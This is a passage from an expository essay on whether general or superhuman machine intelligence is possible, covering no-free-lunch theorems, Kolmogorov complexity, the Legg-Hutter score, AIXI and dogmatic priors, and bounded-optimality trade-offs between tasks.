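The uniform average describes a strange world in which the past is no evidence about the future. Lattimore and Hutter point out that if the sky has been blue for a thousand years, a uniform assumption about its colour still makes green and blue equally likely tomorrow. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that the uniform distribution amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Every kind of intelligence would fail at prediction in such a world, so the theorem gives us little reason to expect one kind to succeed where another fails.

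The theorem still imposes a trade-off, as defenders of step 2 might point out, because whatever a method gains on some problems it has to lose on others. But the loss can be tiny. Explaining why requires a measure of how much pattern a problem contains. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million 1s in a row have a very short program, while a million coin tosses usually need a program about as long as the string itself.

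Few strings are patterned, because there are few short programs to generate them. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard bound. If every string of a given length is equally likely, the probability that a string has a program at least $k$ bits shorter than itself is at most $2^{1-k}$, which is less than one in a million for $k = 21$.

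If a learner predicted perfectly on the one problem in a million that had a pattern, its accuracy on the rest would have to fall only to 49.99995 percent to keep its overall average at 50 percent. The theorem therefore allows a machine to outperform us at every task that has a pattern to find, as long as it does very slightly worse than chance at predicting noise.

### Averages that favour simple problems

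Replacing the uniform average with one that favours simple problems can break the tie. Lattimore and Hutter use the Solomonoff prior, in which a function's weight roughly halves with every extra bit in its shortest program. This prior formalizes Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, and Lattimore and Hutter argue that it favours no particular kind of pattern. The Legg-Hutter score uses a similar weighting.

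With this prior, they prove that a free lunch exists. If a learner has seen all but a fixed number of the cases, and there are enough cases in total, some method has an expected error below one half. They admit that this proposition is "extremely weak", because it doesn't show how far below one half the error falls.

Their second result is stronger. It concerns a method that picks the simplest rule that fits the examples and applies it to everything else. Suppose there are $n$ cases and the learner sees a small share $\theta$ of them, chosen at random. If $n$ is large and the cases themselves are easy to describe, the share of errors on the rest is at most about

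$$\frac{2K(f)}{n\theta},$$

where $K(f)$ is the complexity of the true rule in bits. For a rule that takes 1,000 bits to describe, a million cases and labels on a tenth of them, this comes to about 2 percent. The bound is the same whether the rule concerns handwriting or the weather, so one method handles both.

The method is incomputable, because no program can always find the simplest rule. It also needs a good spread of examples. Lattimore and Hutter describe the sixteen four-digit binary strings, from 0000 to 1111, each labelled with its first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight strings, all labelled 0, will probably conclude that the label is always 0 and get every remaining string wrong. Choosing the examples by coin toss nearly always prevents this.

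The gain for search is much smaller. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under a simplicity-weighted average, some methods do better than others once there are enough points, even when performance is measured only by the number of tries needed to find the maximum. But they also prove that every method's expected number of tries grows in proportion to the number of points, so no method can beat random search by more than a constant factor as that number grows.

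The difficulty comes from functions that are simple but hard to search. A needle-in-a-haystack function is 0 everywhere except at one point, where it is 1. With a million points, it takes only about 20 bits to say where the needle is, so these functions get a good deal of weight. But if the needle is equally likely to be anywhere, every method needs about half a million tries on average to find it. Learning the same function is easy, because a learner can guess 0 everywhere and be wrong only at the needle, which is one case in a million.

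Everitt and colleagues warn against too much pessimism about this, because the constants in their bounds may be extremely small. For a search method that takes 100 bits to describe, their general bound guarantees only that the number of tries is at least around $2^{-100}$ of the number of points, which is no obstacle in practice. So one search method can still be far better than another. But a defender of step 2 can rightly point out that simplicity alone doesn't make a problem easy.

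### Whether the real world is simple

These results would matter little if real problems were as random as coin tosses. Goldblum and colleagues tested whether they are by using neural networks to compress the labels in real datasets, including tables and photographs. They counted everything needed to recover the labels, including the network itself and the corrections for its mistakes. For most of the tables, the total was well below the length of the raw list of labels, which would almost never happen if the labels were random.

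Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether different fields share patterns. They took tables of data on topics such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per entry, and gave the images to networks designed for computer vision. The networks' main built-in assumption, that neighbouring pixels are related, was wrong for these images. The networks still performed well, which Goldblum and colleagues attributed almost entirely to their preference for simple rules. GPT-2, an early language model, showed the same preference even before training, when its internal settings were still random.

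Even if different problems need different assumptions, a system may be able to choose among them. Goldblum and colleagues imagine someone choosing between 100 million models by testing each on 20,000 held-back examples. With a probability above 99 percent, the chosen model's error on new cases will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error in the test. This guarantee assumes that the environment will supply new cases from the same source as the old ones, but a system that needs to know only that much in advance is far from a narrow specialist.

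Wolpert says that appealing to simplicity doesn't refute the theorems, because this means assuming a particular prior and then showing that some methods suit it better than others. Showing that real-world problems aren't uniformly distributed isn't enough either. He and Macready proved another version of the theorem that averages over all possible priors, and methods still tie. A practitioner therefore has to know something about the structure of a problem and use a method that reflects it.

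Wolpert is right about the logic, but the knowledge a searcher needs can be vague. Suppose a searcher knows that the values on the three points never change direction, which excludes only 010 and 101, but doesn't know whether they go up or down. If it tries both ends first, it will find a 1 within two tries whenever there is one. A searcher that starts in the middle sometimes needs a third try. So a searcher can benefit from structure without knowing exactly what form it takes.

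Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer another way to reconcile the theorems with the success of machine learning. They point out that the theorems treat a learning method as something that turns data directly into conclusions, and any such method must have assumptions built in. But many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of rules that might be true. We can justify such a method relative to its model by showing that it does about as well as anyone could with those rules. On this view, cross-validation is better than its opposite, which is choosing the candidate that does worst on held-out data.

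A single learning method can serve many environments if it takes its assumptions as an input, just as the route planner works for any destination a driver types in. But somebody or something still has to supply suitable assumptions, so the method and its supplier together have a built-in bias. The same is true of people, whose assumptions come from evolution and upbringing.

### Agents that act for reward

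Search and learning are narrower than the tasks in the original argument, in which a system acts on its environment and pursues a goal. Hibbard (2008) extended the no-free-lunch idea to these broader tasks in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*. He adapted the Legg-Hutter score to finite state machines, which have a limited number of internal states, and proved a no-free-lunch result for this version. He followed this with a journal article, *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, in 2009.

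Suppose an agent repeatedly presses one of two buttons, and only one of them pays out each time. Each environment is a rule that determines which button pays after every possible history. If we average over all such rules, all policies tie because each wins half the time, including always pressing the left button.

A tie like this makes a score useless as a measure of intelligence, because it gives a chess master and a stone the same mark. Hibbard concluded that we need a less abstract measure. Any measure that distinguishes between agents has to weight some environments more than others, and its designer has to defend that choice.

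### General over which environments?

Defenders of the argument can therefore still claim that generality is always relative to a class of environments. No system can be good at everything, and anyone who calls a system general should say where it works. Hassabis can accept this, since he distinguishes general intelligence from universal intelligence. Defenders can also argue that success in one class of environments doesn't guarantee success in another. For example, a searcher that has learned to start at the right will do badly if the functions begin to slope the other way.

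Real systems may generalize less well than the mathematics allows. The forum essay *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggests that generalizing may be very hard. It notes that institutions, and people working with computers, come closer to general intelligence than individuals do, but still have blind spots. Only evidence from actual systems could establish whether generalizing is that hard in our world, because the theorems apply equally to worlds without any patterns.

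Bostrom defines superintelligence relative to a particular class of tasks, those in the domains that interest people. These domains belong to one physical world, and many involve the same languages and people. The theorems would rule out a machine that far outperforms us in these domains only if the tasks were as patternless as the full set of functions, in which case people would do no better at them than chance.

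## Ranking agents over all computable environments

Anyone who compares agents across many environments has to choose the environments and decide how much each one counts. Legg and Hutter chose the widest class they thought reasonable, every environment that a computer program could generate, and gave simpler environments more weight. Their measure gives any agent, from a fly to a chess program, one number. It is the most developed attempt to build the single scale of intelligence that Kelly says doesn't exist.

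### The Legg-Hutter score

An agent with policy $\pi$ has the score

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}.$$

Each $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all computable ones. The environment provides the rewards, so the goal is part of it and every $\mu$ is a complete task. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the policy's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, which keeps the total finite. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1024, and one with a 13-bit program has an eighth of that weight.

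An environment can involve chance and still be computable. A short program can output the probability of heads, one half, even though no program can predict a run of coin tosses.

The weights have to be unequal, because no uniform average exists over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they regard Occam's razor as part of intelligence. On an IQ test, the correct answer for the number that follows 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 as its first four terms, but its fifth is 58. People who answer 10 are assuming that the simpler rule is more likely. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

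The score ranks simple agents much as most people would. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does superbly at chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue is useless in the other environments. A very basic learner scores higher. It records which actions have led to reward after each observation, takes the best one 90 percent of the time, and otherwise acts at random.

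Planning also helps. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where an agent can either rest at the bottom for a small reward each turn, or climb for no reward and slide down on the next turn for sixteen times the resting reward. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, apart from an occasional random climb, while one that looks two turns ahead keeps climbing.

### AIXI

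Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he named AIXI. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, with the weights above as its prior. After each observation, it raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the others. It works through all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI has no separate rule for exploring. It tries something new when what it would learn is likely to increase its later reward.

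AIXI is the best agent on average, but not necessarily in every environment. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report with Legg and Hutter among its authors, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that a more specialised algorithm may beat AIXI, a generalist, on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is certain to overtake the specialised algorithm only once the set of tasks becomes broad enough.

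No computer can run AIXI. To find $K$ for an environment, a program would have to check whether any shorter program also describes it. Some of the shorter programs run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can identify all of those. Even if we knew $K$, the number of futures to work through would be far too large. Leike (2016) proved a stronger result in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*: no program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on what AIXI would do. Programs can, however, produce such guesses for policies whose expected reward is as close as we like to AIXI's.

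The score itself ignores how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter left this out on purpose. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't consider it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

### Ten rounds with two buttons

Suppose a game has ten rounds, and in each round a player presses the left or the right button. In world A, every left press earns 1 point and every right press earns nothing. In world B, the rewards are reversed. The player doesn't know which world they are in.

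A player who always presses left earns 10 in A and 0 in B. A learner that starts left and switches after a failure earns 10 in A and 9 in B, because it loses only the first round. This learner dominates "always left" on the two worlds. Now suppose that one wrong press ends the game. The learner still earns 10 in A, but it earns 0 in B because it can't use what it has learned.

| Policy | World A | World B | A, a wrong press ends the game | B, a wrong press ends the game |
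|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Start left, switch after a failure | 10 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Start right, switch after a failure | 9 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

To rank the two learners against each other, we need a prior. If world A has weight $w$ and world B has weight $1-w$, then in the forgiving game the learner that starts left averages

$$10w + 9(1-w) = 9 + w,$$

and the learner that starts right averages $10 - w$. Whatever the prior, these averages differ by at most 1. That would still be true if the game had a thousand rounds, so the prior would hardly matter. In the unforgiving game, the averages are $10w$ and $10(1-w)$, and the difference can be as large as 10. Everything then depends on the first press, and only the prior can guide it.

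General learning is useful where mistakes can be undone, but Legg and Hutter give an example where they can't. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or No?" Anyone who answers "Yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth note, a sensible player has noticed the pattern and says "Yes", but this time the questioner shoots him. A player who missed the pattern might have said "No" and survived. Legg and Hutter still consider "Yes" the intelligent answer, because intelligence means choosing what is most likely to succeed given what one knows, though which choice that is depends partly on the prior.

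### The dogmatic prior

The prior depends on the choice of reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs, because the length of a program depends on the machine it is written for. Switching to another machine changes every $K$ by no more than a fixed amount, because a program of fixed length can translate between the two. For pure prediction, the switch adds only a fixed number of mistakes, as in the forgiving game.

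Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the reference machine could reorder agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the machines were simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that the effect on AIXI is not always minor.

They start with any computable policy, such as doing nothing. They then imagine a world that behaves as an ordinary prior would predict while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. They call this zero-reward state hell. The dogmatic prior gives this world a weight of $1/2$ and the ordinary prior a weight of $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. This is a legitimate prior for AIXI because it still gives every computable environment some weight.

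While the agent obeys, the threatening world and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so nothing the agent sees can count against the threat. Its belief in the threat stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. If it deviates, the threatening world pays nothing and the ordinary ones pay at most 1, so its expected reward is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon.$$

AIXI therefore keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from obeying.

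In a ten-round version of the button game, the left button pays 10 cents a round and the right pays a dollar. The agent is 99 percent confident that pressing right even once would stop all payments, and it gives the truth a probability of 1 percent. Pressing left every round earns a dollar. By the agent's estimate, pressing right every round has a 1 percent chance of earning ten dollars, for an expected value of 10 cents. The agent therefore presses left every round and earns one dollar instead of ten. Because it never presses right, it remains just as sure of the danger. It would try the right button only if left paid less than a cent a round.

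Leike and Hutter apply the same idea to predicting a string of bits. A dogmatic AIXI can get stuck with a policy that gets only every third bit right, which earns a third of the possible reward and does worse than random guessing. The problem disappears if the agent cares only about the next reward, because predicted future penalties then don't affect its choices. AIXI correctly learns how much reward its own policy earns, but never learns how much the alternatives would have earned.

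### Turning the ranking upside down

Leike and Hutter can use the dogmatic prior to move agents almost anywhere on the scale. The lowest score belongs to a counterpart of AIXI that minimises its expected reward. No program can reproduce all of this agent's actions, but a finite table can store enough of the early ones that the rest hardly affect the score. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior in favour of this table follows it, so it scores close to the minimum on the original scale.

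They can also keep AIXI the same and change the weights that the score gives to environments. They put nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores almost 0, while any agent that takes a different first action scores almost 1.

Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can likewise get close to the maximum intelligence score for some reference machine. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior in favour of the policy imitates it, and every AIXI gets the highest score under its own prior, so the policy it imitates must score nearly as high.

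If the agent has a fixed lifetime, there is even a machine on which all policies tie, because its programs randomly scramble the agent's actions before the environment receives them.

Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Pareto optimality can't rank agents there, even though it doesn't depend on weights. The button game shows why. The learner that starts left dominates "always left" on worlds A and B. Now add world C, where the first press gives no reward, a left press in round two gives a reward of 1 in every round from then on, and a right press in round two gives no reward from then on. "Always left" earns 9 in world C. The learner gets no reward from its first press, switches to right and earns 0, so it no longer dominates "always left".

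The general proof builds a world like C for any two different policies. The world reproduces a history after which the policies act differently, then gives one of them the maximum reward forever and the other nothing. Such a world is always computable, because its program needs to contain only one finite history and one action. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal, even one that does nothing, so AIXI's Pareto optimality does not show that it is better than any other policy.

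Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. This is a success for critics of a single ranking, because the most ambitious attempt to build one depends on a choice that nobody knows how to make objectively. The result is still well known in the field. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), for example, cites the dogmatic prior as a notable case in which AIXI fails to converge to optimal action.

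But the theorems rely on worlds that single out one policy for reward or punishment. They don't show that doing nothing is a good policy in any world we are likely to meet, and one agent can still dominate another on a smaller set of tasks. On worlds A and B, for example, the learner beats "always left" under every prior that gives B any weight. The claim that a machine outperforms people in virtually all the domains they care about is also about dominance on a limited set of tasks, so it can be made without choosing a reference machine.

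### Natural machines

One possible way to fix the score is to allow only natural reference machines. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind their bad priors are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In a notable attempt, Markus Müller started from how easily each machine can simulate the others and looked for a stable set of probabilities over all machines, but no such set exists.

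Another idea is to require a short translator between any candidate machine and some standard machine. But the standard machine must still be chosen, and the requirement may not exclude dogmatic machines. If $\varepsilon$ is 1/1024, ten extra bits are enough to run the standard machine's programs on the dogmatic machine. To run the dogmatic machine's programs on the standard machine, the translator has to describe the standard machine, the favoured policy and $\varepsilon$, but this description can be short if the policy is to do nothing.

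*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial answer. If a class of machines has desirable properties for prediction, its members can't be free to assign arbitrary weights. This limits what a natural machine could be like but doesn't identify one.

Genewein and colleagues note that theorists often treat the choice of machine as irrelevant, but they think it may matter in practice. They suggest the remedy may be to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train a system on it. Such data can correct some bad assumptions before the agent acts on them, just as a driver can learn about a dangerous bend from other people's crashes. But somebody still has to decide which sources are interesting, and there may be no data on the results of actions nobody has tried.

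### Exploration and its price

Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. AIXI has to start collecting rewards before it knows much, so it relies on its prior, and it keeps the prior's mistakes because it doesn't explore. An agent that explores more, such as BayesExp, can correct them. BayesExp adds periods of deliberate exploration, and its average shortfall from the best possible policy shrinks to zero over time in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine.

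Leike later proved a similar guarantee for Thompson sampling. An agent that uses this method picks a hypothesis at random, favoring likelier ones, and acts for a while as if it were true before picking again. Even a dogmatic agent would sometimes pick a hypothesis that doesn't include the threat and find out what the right button does.

However, to explore, BayesExp has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. In the unforgiving button game, an agent that pressed left successfully for five rounds and then tried right to explore would lose the rest of its winnings. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent can satisfy it by falling into a trap it can't escape. If every policy earns almost nothing there, the agent's policy is as good as any other, so it counts as optimal.

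### Worlds that allow recovery

The guarantees are more useful in environments without traps. Regret is the difference between the reward the best policy would have received and the reward the agent received. In the forgiving button game, either learner has a regret of at most 1, however many rounds there are. Leike proves that in environments where an agent can recover from its mistakes, the regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step goes to zero.

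Even an agent without added exploration can succeed in some of these classes, such as ergodic Markov decision processes, in which it can always return to an earlier state. There, a dogmatic prior does no lasting harm if the agent looks further and further ahead over time. But *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that agents meant to succeed across a vast array of environments can't rely on such simplifying assumptions, which makes objective guarantees hard to prove.

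In the real world, an agent can recover from some mistakes but not others. A chess player who loses can start another game, but a surgeon who cuts an artery may not get a second chance. Genewein and colleagues mention that machines have an advantage here. A program can be restored from a backup with its memories intact, so an accident that would kill a person may do the program very little harm. It could also practise in simulations. Neither backups nor simulations would undo harm to a patient, and a simulation helps only if it resembles the operation closely enough.

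Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could also restrict it to tasks of human interest. They warn that leaving out the other tasks entirely would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, and they consider giving those tasks less weight instead. They describe superintelligence, without using the score literally, as superhuman ability across virtually all tasks that interest people, and they require it to outperform large groups of experts.

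### Bennett's objection

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2024) thinks the difficulty with reference machines comes from a deeper mistake. Software does nothing until hardware interprets it, so he considers the idea of intelligent software flawed. He compares this idea to Descartes' view that an immaterial mind controls the body through the pineal gland. He writes the result of running a program as $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, where $f_1$ is the software, $f_2$ the interpreter and $f_3$ the world, including the body. A claim about how well $f_1$ performs means little unless we also specify $f_2$.

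Bennett's objection is right about software on its own. The same file of 0s and 1s can be a strong chess program on one processor and gibberish on another. But Leike and Hutter's reference machine sets the weights of the environments and needn't be the computer that runs the agent. We can also meet the objection by judging the whole system, with its processor, sensors and motors, because the system's policy already includes whatever the interpreter contributes.

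Bennett's own solution is to treat the mind as part of the environment. Each system has a vocabulary, a finite set of facts that its body or circuitry can express. Within that vocabulary, the best policy to learn is the least specific one that still gives the right outputs. For example, a driver who has had to stop at red lights on three streets could learn to stop at red lights on those streets, or at red lights anywhere. The second rule applies to more situations, so Bennett's method selects it. A system reaches the upper bound on intelligence when it uses this method with the best vocabulary for the task.

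Bennett claims that this bound is objective. His argument assumes that all tasks within a vocabulary are equally likely, because otherwise the environment would favor some goals over others. But equal weights are also a choice of prior, and they depend on how we divide the world into states and tasks.

Bennett says that no real system can reach the bound, because we can build only systems with finite vocabularies, and he expects artificial general intelligence to be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed. The fact that machines can't reach the bound gives little support to that expectation. Human bodies and brains are finite too, and Bennett doesn't estimate how far below the bound people or machines must remain, so a machine could fall well short of it and still be far more intelligent than people.

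### Whether a maximum limits growth

If some agent has the highest possible score, intelligence can't grow without limit. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) says that, taken at face value, this would rule out an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence far beyond the human level.

He begins with a world that consists only of noughts and crosses. Perfect play is easy to learn, and a faster computer would make a perfect player quicker but no more skilled. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every line of play to the end takes far too much computation. Chess programs can therefore keep improving without ever reaching perfect play.

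How dramatic the improvement looks depends on the scale. Suppose perfect play scores 1 and a program's score $I$ rises steadily towards it. If we measure intelligence by

$$\frac{1}{1-I}$$

instead, scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the numbers go to infinity as $I$ approaches 1. The program and its games are the same on both scales. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program that scores 0.001 more seems only a tiny bit more intelligent.

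But he also says that small differences may have large effects. In a society of agents that were all close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survived or gained power, as a split second can decide a race. He admits that the analogy with sport is weak, but it is enough to show that a limit on scores doesn't by itself limit what the leading agent can do to the others.

How much the ceiling matters in practice depends on how far below it we are. Hutter doubts that people are already nearly optimal at achieving their goals, but he can't rule it out. He sees no good argument that humans are near the top of even the possible biological scale, and thinks machines could plausibly do better than us in a wider range of environments. Legg and Hutter were also unsure where people would rank. They expected us to handle extremely simple environments well, but noted that much of the brain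 is specialised for processing information from human senses.

Leike and Hutter's later results make it harder to use the score to judge how much room there is above human intelligence. If a program could imitate a person, then that person's policy scores close to the maximum for some reference machine. The question makes sense only after we have chosen the weights or named the tasks, such as chess, where there is plenty of room above us.

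An agent with the maximum score wouldn't necessarily prevail over the rest, because AIXI is a policy that more than one agent can follow. Hutter imagines a virtual world where competing agents gain more and more computing power, and he expects it to approach "a society of AIXIs", limited only by their resources.

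## Limited computation and the trade-off between tasks

The definitions of AIXI and the Legg-Hutter score don't take into account how much computation an agent needs. Real systems have limited computation, and step 3 of the argument holds that this forces trade-offs between tasks. If so, a system that gets better at some tasks should get worse at others.

The economist Herbert Simon built a theory of human choice on these limits in the 1950s and called it bounded rationality. People rarely have enough time or information to find the best option, so they "satisfice": they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets the standard. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) points out that an agent with limited resources can't search forever, because it loses out in the meantime. Someone who tried to visit every flat in a city before choosing one, for example,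 would lose good flats to other renters.

### The best program for a given machine

Simon described how people cope with their limits, but a designer also wants to know how well a limited machine could possibly do. In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. A program is bounded optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environments:

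$$l^{*} = \underset{l \in L_M}{\arg\max}\; V(l, M, E, U).$$

Here $M$ is the machine, $L_M$ is the set of programs it can run, $E$ is the class of environments and $U$ defines success. $V$ measures how well program $l$ does on $M$. The definition compares whole programs rather than single actions, because a program can fail by finding the best action too late.

Suppose a computer uses a camera above a conveyor belt to detect bruised apples. A quick program takes a tenth of a second per apple and detects 80 percent of the bruises, while a thorough one takes four tenths of a second and detects 98 percent. If two apples pass each second, the thorough program is better. If five pass each second, the thorough program can't finish in time, so the quick one is better. With a processor three times as fast, the thorough program would finish in time and be better again. The best program therefore depends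 on the machine as well as the task.

With many machines and many tasks, there will be many best programs, which fits the claim in step 5 that there are many intelligences. But bounded optimality only compares programs on the same machine. Even if the quick program is the best one for the slow processor, the thorough program on the fast processor still spots more bruises.

Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has this property if, when run on a machine that is faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well on sufficiently complex problems as any program on the original machine.

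### A price on thinking

Instead of a fixed limit, Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, put a price on computation. Their agent starts with a default behaviour, and any departure from it costs something. It chooses the probabilities $p(x)$ of its possible actions to maximise

$$\sum_x p(x)\,U(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

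The first sum is expected utility, the average value of what the agent does. The second compares its choices with the default probabilities $p_0(x)$, and $1/\beta$ is the price of each unit of departure. This measure of departure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) also uses as the cost of acquiring information. The best probabilities are

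$$p(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{\sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{\beta U(y)}}.$$

If $\beta$ is zero, the penalty on thinking is so high that the agent sticks to its default. As $\beta$ grows, the penalty shrinks and the agent approaches the classical ideal of always taking the best action.

Suppose the driver from the first example habitually takes the ring road nine mornings out of ten and the bridge on the tenth. Arriving on time is worth 1 and arriving late 0. With $\beta = 2$, on a morning when only the bridge is fast enough, the formula gives her a 45 percent chance of taking it. Choosing the bridge with certainty would carry a computation penalty of about 1.15, which is more than the value of arriving on time. On a morning when only the ring road is fast enough, she has a 98.5 percent chance of taking it.

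A driver without the habit, who is equally likely to start with either route in mind, chooses correctly 88 percent of the time on both kinds of morning. So at this value of $\beta$, neither driver does better than the other on both kinds. But if the second driver's $\beta$ rises to 5, she chooses correctly 99.3 percent of the time on both, and beats the first driver even on the mornings that suit the first driver's habit.

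### A budget for two tasks

The same pattern appears in a simpler model, which is only an illustration and doesn't describe any real system. Suppose that success at a task is

$$1 - e^{-c},$$

where $c$ is the amount of computation spent on it. The first unit helps most, and each further unit adds less. A specialist spends its whole budget on one task, while a generalist divides its budget equally between two.

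| System | Budget | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in A | 4 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Specialist in B | 4 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Generalist | 4 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Larger generalist | 10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With a budget of 4, no system dominates another, and a gain on one task requires a loss on the other. The generalist with a budget of 10 dominates all three smaller systems. It could still raise its score on task A by neglecting task B, and a specialist with the same budget would narrowly beat it on task A. A fixed budget therefore forces trade-offs between tasks, but a larger system can still dominate a smaller one.

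How much larger a generalist's budget has to be depends on the competition. A generalist needs more than 400 units to beat a hundred specialists at their own tasks if each specialist has 4. No finite budget is enough to beat specialists at infinitely many tasks, as Goldfeder and colleagues' example of energy spread over endless tasks shows. But the generalist needs only slightly more than 4 units to beat one person who spreads 4 evenly over the same hundred tasks. Outdoing any one person takes much less computation than outdoing every human expert, because people specialise too.

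The model assumes that extra computation always brings a reasonable amount of success, but for some tasks it doesn't. A chess player has roughly 35 legal moves at each turn, so a program that examined every line of play would see only about two moves further ahead with a thousand times the computing power. Lawrence similarly wrote, in his 2016 discussion of Bostrom's book, that computers took about twenty years to get from beating people at chess to beating them at Go, largely because Go offers about ten times as many moves at each turn.

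Genewein and colleagues note, however, that breakthroughs in chess and elsewhere usually come from searching more efficiently, not from brute force. A larger budget is therefore less of an advantage than it is in the model, because somebody has to find the better method first.

Two other assumptions make the trade-off look worse than it may be. One is that computation used on task A doesn't help with task B. If both tasks required only reading, and learning to read took the whole budget of 4, one system would score 0.98 on each. The other is that the system must divide its budget in advance. A computer can store two specialist programs and run whichever one it needs. If the tasks come one at a time, it can use all 4 units on each and again score 0.98 on both, though someone has to develop and store both programs.

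### Lawrence on communication

More computation wouldn't help with an ability that comes from having too little of something. Lawrence suspected that human emotional intelligence might be one such ability. He defined a superintelligence as a system that dominates us, and argued that such a system might be impossible because our abilities are interconnected and improving one could worsen another. He added that settling the question would require more precise definitions and a better description of what people can do.

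His argument rests on the ratio of computation to communication, which he calls the embodiment factor. In 2016, he assumed a computer that performs 10 billion operations a second and sends a billion bits a second, for a ratio of 10. For the brain, he assumed $10^{15}$ operations a second and speech at about 100 bits a second:

$$\frac{10^{15}}{100} = 10^{13}.$$

These figures are very rough. A year later, *Living Together* (Lawrence, 2017) used an estimate of $10^{18}$ operations a second for the brain, which raised the human ratio to $10^{16}$. But the contrast doesn't depend on precise numbers. Even if Lawrence's first estimate for the brain were a million times too high, the human ratio would still be a million times the computer's.

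Because people can share so little of what they think, they have to work out what others are thinking. Lawrence retells a scene that a playwright described to him. A man whose partner's mother is seriously ill comes home to find his partner silent on the sofa. He goes straight to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink, and when she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears because she realises he knows. Neither of them speaks. Lawrence suggested in 2016 that if emotional intelligence results from limited communication, a machine might not be able to reproduce it without accepting the same limit.

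Lawrence also argues that the narrow channel through which people communicate forces them to form deep models of the world and of one another, and that a machine that can exchange everything may never need to form them. Genewein and colleagues take this argument seriously. They reply that AI models trained on human data seem able to reason with human abstractions, at least to some degree, but they leave open whether this is enough.

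Lawrence's account may well explain how people acquired the skill, but that doesn't mean the skill requires the limit. Sailors learned to steer by the stars because they had no satellite navigation, but someone with a satellite receiver can still learn to do it. Engineers could also train part of a machine to communicate through a narrow channel and leave the rest with a fast connection. Lawrence has identified a kind of ability that extra computation might not improve, but he hasn't shown that people have any such ability that machines can't match.

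### The case for specialisation

Hoel states the trade-off more boldly in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*: "Becoming more intelligent at X often makes you worse at Y". He expects a "tangled bank" of machine intelligences, each adapted like a species to its own niche, such as filtering spam, landing planes or doing taxes. He doesn't rule out the more modest idea of a machine that beats people at the problems people are good at, which he compares to one organism outcompeting another for the same niche. For the sake of argument, he supposes that such a machine is a hundred times smarter than us at all of those problems.

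Goldfeder and colleagues argue this in more detail. In biology, a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one. Markets likewise eliminate firms that don't perform well enough. In machine learning, training one network on several tasks can help if the tasks are related. But if they compete for the network's capacity, or require opposite changes to its internal settings, performance can fall, an effect called negative transfer.

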